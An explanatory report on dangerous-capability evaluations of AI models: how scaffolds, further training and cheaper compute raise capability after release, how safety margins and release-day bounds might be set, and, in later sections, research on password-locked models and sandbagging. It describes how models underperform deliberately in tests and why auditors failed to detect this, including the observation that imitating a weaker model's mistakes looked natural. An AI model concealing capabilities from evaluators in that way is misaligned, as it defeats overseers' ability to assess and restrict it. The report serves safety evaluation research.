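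OpenAI's own work had therefore added about three times as much as METR's. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for this kind of work. Two popular open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so a careless choice of program can also lower a score.

METR explains why its estimates could be too high or too low. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained model, which probably made OpenAI's contribution look larger. But METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's commercial service, and someone with its parameters might have improved it more. Few of the tasks resembled dangerous work, and OpenAI may have left more room for improvement on tasks it had no reason to train for.

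### Newer software, same model

Later studies of coding agents found both larger and smaller gains. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a result from Pimpale and co-authors (2025) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The model solved 33% of them with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. The 29-point difference is more than three times the gain METR got over OpenAI's trained model.

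The UK AI Security Institute followed the same kind of test over time. In late 2024, the best agent software written by outside developers raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a basic agent using the strongest model. In the institute's historical data, a new model with basic agent software did not match the previous generation's best agent. The advantage had shrunk by 2025. The institute can't tell whether agent software now matters less, the test has become too easy, or developers need more time to adapt their software to new models.

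METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares specialised coding software with METR's own general-purpose agents. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. When METR recalculated the results for many random samples of the data, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Anthropic's Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's Codex in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token limit for Claude Code barely changed its result.

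However, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports notable improvements when models from OpenAI and Anthropic used their developers' own software. The two findings are compatible because *SWE Atlas* compared that software with a deliberately minimal agent, which left much more room for improvement than the agents METR had already developed for its own tests.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of time alone. The study kept one open-weight model fixed and ran it with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a program that turns a language model into a coding agent. Each release tried to fix the same 50 software bugs twice. Success rates ranged from 23% to 39%, with no statistically significant upward trend, and one of the earliest releases did best.

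Part of that range is due to chance. Two runs of the same release had the same result on 87.7% of the tasks, which implies that chance alone would spread the scores of 35 equally good releases over roughly 25% to 36%. The observed range is somewhat wider, so some releases probably were better than others. A worse update does not reduce accessible capability as long as users can still install the older version.

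Averages can also hide gains for a user who tries several programs. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five agent programs on the same model. The best one solved 147 software issues, but the five together solved 184, and only 52 were solved by all five. A user who could run every program and recognise a correct fix would therefore solve 25% more issues than with the best program alone. Some of this gain comes from making five attempts, since running the best program five times would also have solved more issues.

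None of these studies measures performance on hazardous tasks, but they suggest that later gains depend heavily on how thoroughly the first evaluator tested the model. A later user might score 30 percentage points higher if the first test was quick and used basic software, while new agent software may add little after a thorough test. A new training method could still produce a large gain in either case.

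### The falling price of a fixed capability

Many people may soon be able to afford a capability that few can afford today. Estimates of how fast this happens differ widely, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that roughly agree. Epoch AI found that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year. Gundlach and co-authors (2025) estimated that efficiency improves about threefold a year. Their estimate excludes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, so the price users pay should fall faster.

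MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. It looks at models that reached a given level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model, and estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability halves about every two months. The estimate depends on subjective weights for the different capability levels, so it is less certain than its precision suggests. It may also include savings from training on stronger models' answers, which frontier developers cannot do.

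Suppose training a model with some hazardous capability costs $10 million today. If the cost falls threefold a year, it will be about $1.1 million after two years. If it falls 60-fold a year, it will be under $3,000, which individuals could afford.

Training costs and user costs also affect different quantities. A cheaper model that matches an older release reduces the older release's marginal capability. The older release's accessible capability rises only if that model becomes cheaper to run, for example through better hardware, or if someone applies the new methods to it. A margin for later gains on one release should therefore not include the whole fall in price.

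The price per token can fall while the price per task rises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's tests, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by 10 to 20. At the same price per token, an answer with extended thinking would cost 20 to 60 times as much as one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agent software can also increase token use. Over the releases that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested, average use rose from about 391,000 tokens per task to nearly 668,000. If the price per token had fallen to a third over the same period, the price per attempt would have fallen only to 57% of its original level.

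In the same study, a successful attempt used about 259,000 tokens on average and a failed one about 698,000. With a success rate of 30.5%, each solved task therefore took about 1.8 million tokens including failed attempts, seven times what the successful attempt alone used.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40 depending on the agent software, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points. If prices fell threefold each year, a user would have to wait more than three years to save as much as the largest of these differences would save immediately. This is another reason to track the cost per success, as Irregular recommends.

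### Setting a safety margin

A safety margin is the distance between the score at which a developer acts and the score that would be dangerous. It allows for gains that the evaluator missed or that other people find later.

Compute-equivalent gain offers one way to set the alarm threshold. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its developer trains it with an amount of computing *D*, and the developer expects later enhancements to improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Those enhancements could make a model trained with *D*/5 dangerous without any change to its main training, so the threshold must be set at *D*/5.

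Developers measure scores, so they have to convert this factor into points. If 60% is the dangerous score and each tenfold increase in computing adds 20 points, as in the earlier example, the results are:

| Expected later gain | Alarm at | Score that triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1/2 of *D* | 54% |
| 5 times | 1/5 of *D* | 46% |
| 10 times | 1/10 of *D* | 40% |
| 25 times | 1/25 of *D* | 32% |

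The conversion works only if the developer knows how much scores on the hazardous tasks themselves rise with extra compute. If scores rise 30 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 20, a fivefold gain raises scores by 21 points, and the alarm must be set at 39%.

A developer could also subtract a measured gain directly from the threshold. Using METR's 8 points would put the alarm at 52%, while using the 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would put it at 31%. The smaller figure suits a model that skilled evaluators have already tested thoroughly, and the larger one suits a model that has only had a quick test. But a wide margin would lead the developer to restrict many models that never become dangerous.

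Comparison with other models offers a third kind of evidence. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the high end of model performance after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. This level rises consistently with compute, while the scores of models without post-training often do not. If a new model scores well below the level for its compute, other people have probably found techniques that its developer has not yet used. The method does not account for techniques that nobody has tried.

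The margin also has to cover gains made before the developer can next respond. If later gains amount to a factor of 5 per year and a developer retests a hosted model every six months, the margin between tests needs to be a factor of about 2.2. After an open-weight release, the developer has no such opportunity to respond, so covering two years of use would require a factor of 25. These figures rest on the strong assumption that the rate is constant, and the next section considers whether any such margin is a bound.

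### Margins in company frameworks

Davidson and colleagues give an early example of a safety margin in a company's rules. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if a model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered a danger threshold met if the model passed at least half the tasks. The company presented these low figures as a cautious choice to leave a safety buffer.

The buffer left by the 10% rule may be smaller than it looks, because it can't fully cover both repeated attempts and later gains. At a 10% success rate, seven independent attempts give about a 52% chance of at least one success, so repetition alone could use up much of the buffer on release day.

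By 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

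Stelling and colleagues argue that danger thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Most frameworks provide a poor basis for setting those margins. On risk analysis and evaluation, the median score was 17%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every other company would still have reached only 39%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, so a company could not measure how far it was from a threshold.

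These scores cover written commitments, and a company may leave a larger or smaller margin in practice than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened in later versions without a clear explanation, and that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors. A margin below a threshold gives little protection if a rival's release can move that threshold.

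The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can show compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. The Office can then review how the developer treats capability gains after release. California's SB-53 also gives frameworks legal force, with fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Both laws are weaker when a framework is vague, because a promise to leave "an appropriate margin" is almost impossible to break. A more specific promise, such as one to act at one fifth of a stated level, can be checked.

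Stelling and colleagues add that better agent software may require stronger safeguards even when the model has not changed. A developer that hosts its model can strengthen its safeguards in response, and Davidson and colleagues accept that close monitoring could justify a smaller margin.

There is still little evidence for any particular size of margin. METR made its 2024 measurement for this purpose, but it used a 2023 model and mostly harmless tasks. Developers could produce better evidence by taking models they released one or two years ago and retesting them on the original hazardous tasks with current software and training methods. The increase in each model's score would show how large its margin should have been.

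## When a bound set at release still holds

A measured score is only a lower bound on what users can obtain. Developers and governments usually want an upper bound, a score that no user will exceed. The measured score is an upper bound only if the evaluators did at least as well on the tasks as any user will.

Evaluators can meet this condition without finding the same methods as users. Suppose the best score a user could reach is 45%. If the evaluators reached 48% by a different method, their score is a valid upper bound, but a score of 40% would not be. Nobody can tell from the score alone which case applies, so the evidence has to come from comparing the evaluators with the users.

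Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to check whether a test has brought out everything the model can do. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Other researchers then gave the same model better agent software, and it exploited 71% with one attempt at each and 100% with several, so 5% would have been too low as an upper bound by a factor of 20.

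A model can also learn a missing skill from material in its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may look safe, but reach the required level once someone gives it the right examples.

Barnett and Thiergart treat misuse as a partial exception. An evaluator worried about misuse only has to match what people can get out of a model, which may be much less than everything it could do. If evaluators reliably get more out of a model than attackers do, the evaluation results can set an upper limit on misuse. Barnett and Thiergart thought this was possible in principle but that evaluations in 2024 were far from achieving it.

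### Evaluators as stand-ins for attackers

Josh Clymer's essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, written for the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, examines when evaluators can meet this condition. He describes elicitation as replacing the people a developer worries about with a "bounding adversary", a team of testers who are at least as dangerous. If the team fails to achieve something, those people should fail too.

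A bound set at release works best when the deployment is stationary, meaning the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and when the developer has a limited class of users in mind. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The team is probably larger than all the likely lone attackers combined, and each member is probably more skilled. The team works about 16,000 hours in a month, which would take one person working 20 hours a week about 15 years. Clymer compares skill as well as labour because a single good idea can be worth more than a thousand hours of routine testing.

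The comparison is much less favourable when the team has to represent a large community. Suppose 10,000 people experiment with a model over a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of finding a method that makes it much more capable. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is above 99.9%, and everyone can use the method once it is published. A team of 100 testers who are each ten times as likely to succeed has only a 63% chance of finding such a method.

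Clymer replies that testers can read the same published research as lone attackers, so a good team keeps up with them. That is true only until the test ends, because people go on publishing afterward. He accepts that a developer probably cannot build a stand-in for the machine learning research community. He suggests forecasting later improvements, which is the purpose of the safety margins described earlier, and repeating the evaluation as conditions change. Each test then covers a short period during which the developer can treat the deployment as fixed. This answer depends on the model staying secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to the results.

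### Retesting after release

For a hosted release, repeated testing can work fairly well. Suppose a developer retests every six months and needs another month to run the tests and tighten the safeguards. A new technique that appears just after one round could remain usable for about seven months. If techniques appear at random times, the average is about four months. Retesting whenever someone publishes an important new method would shorten that time, so it is probably better than following a fixed schedule.

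Evaluators can only retest with methods they know about. A criminal group may have a technique it never publishes, but with a hosted model its requests still go through the developer's servers, where monitoring may reveal the technique. The developer also has to be willing to act. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use would be expensive, and a developer that would never do so can't count withdrawal as part of its response.

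Retesting a model after an open-weight release might help software makers decide what to repair first, or help governments prepare for attacks. But it does not restore the bound, because the developer can't change the copies that other people hold. Barnett and Thiergart add that open weights put attackers in essentially the same position as evaluators, who lose the advantage of private access to a model without safeguards.

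Theft of the parameters creates a similar problem for a hosted model, but only the thieves and anyone they share the files with benefit. The developer may not know about the theft, and could keep retesting the hosted model and tightening its filters, believing that its bound still held, while the thieves used a copy that those filters do not affect. If they stole a helpful-only version, they would not have to remove any refusals. According to Barnett and Thiergart, experts in 2024 believed that determined state actors could steal the parameters of leading models.

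A bound for customers of the hosted service is therefore of little use for estimating what a thief could do, which requires a separate estimate based on full access to the parameters. Anyone able to steal a well-protected model is also likely to be skilled and well funded, so evaluators have to stand in for a much stronger adversary. Barnett and Thiergart observe that evaluators cannot easily check whether they match a state agency, because its abilities are secret. They also note that a sophisticated group may find it easier to pursue its aims directly than to spend heavily on drawing out the capabilities of a model no better than its own staff. The group has more reason to use the model if it surpasses human experts or can automate attacks on a large scale.

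### How much elicitation is enough

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a target close to Clymer's: an evaluation should find the score a model could likely reach with about as much further training, prompting and computing as a motivated attacker would use. The paper notes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so there is no clear point at which to stop. Google DeepMind thinks a rule of putting in more effort than an attacker would, adjusted for quality, is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. It leaves the right amount of elicitation as an open question.

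This is a real disagreement with Clymer, because a team can act as a bounding adversary only if it is at least as capable as the people it replaces. How hard his condition is to meet depends on the attacker. A team might outwork a hobbyist in a few weeks on a modest budget, which seems little to ask before releasing a model to millions of people. Outworking a state agency could take years, and Google DeepMind's objection is more persuasive in that case.

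A score can have an upper bound even if further improvement is always possible. Suppose later researchers add 8 percentage points to a score, then 4, then 2, then 1, with each gain half as large as the last. However many gains follow, the total never reaches 16 points. An evaluator who had good reason to expect this pattern could set a bound 16 points above the measured score. But gains do not reliably follow such a pattern, and one new training method can add more than all the recent improvements combined.

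*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) also notes that elicitation techniques improve so quickly that a fixed list of required methods would soon be out of date, and that stronger elicitation often needs more money and time. It recommends using current agent software, repeatedly finding and correcting the model's mistakes, and, where possible, training the model further on correct examples. These are sensible minimum requirements, but a team could meet all of them and still elicit less capability than a particular attacker would.

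Company policies tend to describe the attacker only vaguely. In one framework, the company commits to extrapolating from the resources used for elicitation to those of the actors in its threat models. Stelling and colleagues scored the framework 75% on this criterion, but asked for more detail on what those resources are and how much compute the company uses for further training.

### Capability that is already there

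A bound set at release is most fragile when a little further training would push the model past it. That training can bring out a latent capability, which the model's parameters already hold but its ordinary behaviour does not show, or it can teach the model something new. The two cases may have the same scores before training and the same scores after it, even though bringing out a latent capability usually takes an attacker far fewer resources.

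*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell them apart. Its measure starts from loss, which is low when a model gives the correct answer a high probability. In bits, the loss is −log₂ of that probability, so a loss of 2 bits means a probability of 25%, and a loss of 0.2 bits means about 87%.

The researchers record the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it. They subtract the loss that the finished model has, on average, on new examples of the same kind. Excess description length, or EDL, is the sum of these differences:

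EDL = (*ℓ*₁ − *L*) + (*ℓ*₂ − *L*) + … + (*ℓ*ₙ − *L*),

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the loss on example *i* before the update and *L* is the final loss on new examples.

Suppose two models start at 2 bits and finish at 0.2 bits. The first stays at 2 bits for 50 examples and the second for 5,000, and each then drops straight to 0.2. Each example before the drop adds 1.8 bits to the EDL and later examples add nothing, so the EDL is 90 bits for the first model and 9,000 bits for the second.

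EDL also has a meaning in terms of sending messages. Imagine that one person sends the correct answers to another, and both train identical copies of the model as they go. Answers that the model already predicts well need fewer bits to send. For 10,000 examples, the totals are:

| | Drops after 50 examples | Drops after 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to send all the answers during training | 2,090 | 11,000 |
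| Bits the finished model would need for 10,000 new answers | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| EDL | 90 | 9,000 |

The difference is the information the model absorbed from the training data and can use on new examples. If the loss fell steadily over the first 50 examples instead of all at once, the EDL would be about 45 bits.

A low EDL is evidence of latent capability only if performance also improved a lot. When the training answers are random, the model has nothing useful to learn and the expected EDL is zero. An evaluator who looked only at EDL could mistake this failure to learn for easy elicitation.

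Elicitation can need so little information because the model may be uncertain only about which of its skills to use. Donoway and colleagues describe a model that, when asked "What is 2 + 2?", could reply "4" or "A simple addition problem". The model can already add, so one example is enough to show it which kind of reply the user wants.

Teaching a model a task can involve many separate pieces of knowledge. If a task depends on 100 facts and each training example covers one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see every fact. Donoway and colleagues expect the EDL per example to rise for a while as a model learns such a task, whereas in elicitation it falls as the dataset grows. A model may also learn the required answer format very quickly, which can hide this pattern, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

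### Why a high value is not reassuring

Donoway and colleagues note that EDL depends on the training method as well as the model and the data. A measured EDL is therefore an upper limit on what an attacker needs, like the number of training steps counted in a tampering test. A result of 9,000 bits shows that 9,000 are enough, but an attacker with better examples or another training method might need only 90.

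Converting EDL into money also requires knowing what the examples cost. If experts charge $100 to write each one, 50 examples cost $5,000 and 5,000 cost $500,000. If a stronger model can write them for 10 cents each, the costs are $5 and $500. The capability that had to be taught would then be nearly as accessible as the latent one, although neither EDL value would have changed.

*Bits That Count* appears to report the experiments that Donoway and colleagues announced as a companion to their theory. It finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example elicited a large share of the performance the model could reach. The experiments covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, none of which is hazardous in itself.

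In the most useful experiment that Donoway and colleagues preview, a causal test, they taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication, before training it on the target task. The target training then showed the pattern of elicitation rather than teaching, and it needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. This suggests that a developer could make a hazardous skill much easier to elicit by teaching a model harmless skills that the hazardous one builds on. A low EDL in the final stage also leaves out the earlier training, so an attacker who starts with a less prepared model may need much more training.

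Other experiments measured how little of a model has to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures the performance gap between models fresh from their main training and the same models after full further training. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of this gap, and training between a thousand and a few tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At two bytes per parameter, 10,000 new values take up about 20 kilobytes, so they would be very easy to share.

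*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes a capability that is latent in a large model but apparently absent from smaller ones. The researchers trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Just 29 solutions brought out substantial reasoning ability in the 32-billion-parameter version, while the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions improved little or got worse.

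The smaller models' loss on held-out examples improved even though their reasoning did not. This is a serious limitation for EDL, which is calculated entirely from losses, because a model can get better at predicting the text of a solution without getting better at solving problems. The theory also covers only training on examples with known answers, and not yet reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score. It can't measure what an attacker might gain from better tools or agent software.

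### Skills hidden behind a password

Nobody knows in advance which capabilities are latent in an ordinary model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created models with known latent capabilities. They trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the latent capabilities without the password. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

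On tasks with long answers, a single high-quality demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer contains so little information. Training on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when each subject had a different password. For example, training on one area of mathematics recovered performance across the whole set of mathematics problems.

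Training recovered less, or nothing, in several situations:

- When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model surpassed that model but often remained far below its own hidden level. More demonstrations did not solve this.
- When the locked model could not imitate the demonstrations well, as in the code explanations, some of the gap remained.
- When the demonstrations came from a subject that the researchers had never locked, training on them did little to unlock the others.
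- When there were no demonstrations and the visible performance was very poor, reinforcement learning could fail because the model almost never produced a good answer to learn from.

One of the methods illustrates the last problem. In each round, the model wrote 640 answers, and the researchers trained it on the best 64. If 10% of the answers were correct, there would be about 64 correct ones to train on. If only one in 1,000 were correct, most rounds would produce one or none, and nearly all the training examples would be wrong.

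The result for weaker demonstrations mattered for Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which tested for hazardous skills by training the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that such a test supports a weaker claim than it seems to. An evaluator who lacks good demonstrations could report a score well below what an attacker with a skilled specialist could obtain.

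These locks may also be easier to undo than natural ones, because the researchers added most of them by further training, after the model had learned the skills. When they trained very small models from scratch with the lock in place, unlocking took two to four times as much data, which is still not much. Real models may hide capabilities for more complicated reasons than whether a password is present. The experiments also do not measure what a model could gain from new tools or from learning entirely new skills.

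Later work on similar models shows that conclusions about elicitation can quickly become outdated. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) found that further training recovered hidden capabilities, but that a form of steering, which adds a fixed change to a model's internal activity, did not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) revisited that result with a method that sets selected parts of the internal activity to the level they have when the model performs honestly. This recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven models. A developer who concluded in 2025 that only further training could recover a hidden capability would have had to revise that conclusion by August 2026.

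In the same experiments, performance stayed low until the change to the internal activity passed a threshold, and then recovered. More generally, if an evaluator increases the strength of an intervention in several small steps and the score does not move, the next step may still have a large effect.

### Models that underperform in tests

Sandbagging means concealing a capability during an evaluation. A developer could train a model to do this, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding high emissions from regulators. Careless safety training could also cause it, and a future model might do it to avoid restrictions. In each case, the release-day score would be too low, and a user who found a way around the sandbagging would get more capability from the model than the evaluators did.

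In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could detect models trained to underperform. One team trained five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two of them performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless. The team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. The investigators, a second team, then had 160 person-hours to find the underperforming models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining internal activity.

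The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right, still worse than guessing. Imitating a weaker model's answers hid underperformance effectively because the resulting mistakes looked natural.

Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both models. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement does not reliably indicate sandbagging. This is not a problem for an estimate of accessible capability, because a user with one example can get the higher score whether or not the model was concealing anything.

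Evaluators therefore don't need to know why a model scores poorly. They can train it on a few correct examples and report the best result, which is roughly what Taylor and colleagues recommend for now. The examples have to come from the task being tested, because training on other tasks and general training against refusals both failed. The study used only one base model and tests with clear answers. The researchers also caution that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform for other reasons.

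The training data may lack correct examples of the task that matters. Clymer describes a developer with ten dangerous tasks who picks five at random for training and keeps five for testing. If a model sandbags on only one task, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set. Training might then never correct the sandbagging, and the model would appear to lack the skill. A developer can reduce this risk by training on examples of every task it intends to measure, as long as it holds back other examples for the test.

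Statistical signs of sandbagging are less dependable. If someone guesses on 100 four-option questions, the expected score is 25, and a score of 15 or lower occurs only about 1% of the time. A score that low suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. Neuropsychologists use this principle to detect patients who fake an impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied it to small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. If the correct answers are evenly spread across positions, this produces a score near 25, and the test does not detect the sandbagging.

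Examining internal activity has also produced mixed results. In the auditing game, automated detectors flagged deception in one underperforming model but gave false alarms on other models because of their odd habits. A research overview in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that such detectors vary from model to model and struggle with unfamiliar types of deception. If they find no deception, that is weak support for an upper bound.

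### What a release-day bound can claim

A bound set at release is largely meaningless if it has no end date. The GPT-4 Turbo result and the unexpected success of a new elicitation method both support this. Nobody can know what every future researcher will do with an open-weight model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) noted that a model might use other models released later as tools, and no test at release can include models that do not exist yet.

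A bound set at release can still hold if it makes a narrower claim. The first GPT-4 Turbo test used much weaker agent software than the second, so the comparison is better evidence against careless bounds than against all bounds. If 100 skilled testers spend a month on a hosted model and cannot get it to complete any part of a task, it is reasonable to expect a beginner with $500 to fail next week too. This evidence is weaker for more capable users and longer periods.

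A second position is that a bound is valid for a stated user, budget and period. A developer might write that it is 90% confident that no one with an undergraduate biology degree, $5,000 and 300 hours will score above 35% on a named set of tasks through its hosted service before 30 June 2027. Other people can check whether the testers were better equipped than this user and, later, whether the claim was true. This fits Clymer's analysis and gives a workable answer to Google DeepMind's question, since the right amount of elicitation is whatever supports the stated claim.

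For a hosted model, the period a bound covers can end at the next retest. An open-weight release is permanent, so a bound that lasts two years can support it only if there is a separate reason to think that attackers will gain little after that. For example, the developer might expect that software makers will have repaired the relevant flaws by then, or that equally capable models will be widely available anyway.

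On a third view, a bound is valid only if the evaluator has also measured the cost of raising the score further. Suppose two models both score 30% for a user with $10,000, and 50% would be dangerous. Evaluators bring the first to 50% by spending another $5,000 on training, but spend $2 million on the second without reaching 50%. Both models have the same bound on release day, but the first model's bound would fail if prices fell modestly or if a single person published the trained version. A report that gave only the 30% score would omit this difference.

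The third position is a good rule for reporting, but nobody can fully meet it as a strict requirement. The $5,000 is only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest route, and the $2 million shows only that certain methods failed, so a cheaper one might still work. The second position is the most defensible of the three, and the cost of going further is among the best evidence for how long its stated period should be. If a few examples are enough to pass the danger level, the developer should not claim any lasting bound for an open-weight release.

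Developers who state bounds in this form can also build a track record. If a company issues 20 independent bounds and is right to be 95% confident in each, it should expect about one to fail. The chance of four or more failures would be under 2%, so four would be strong evidence that the company had been overconfident. Outsiders could count the failures only if the company had published the user, the budget and the end date for each bound in advance.
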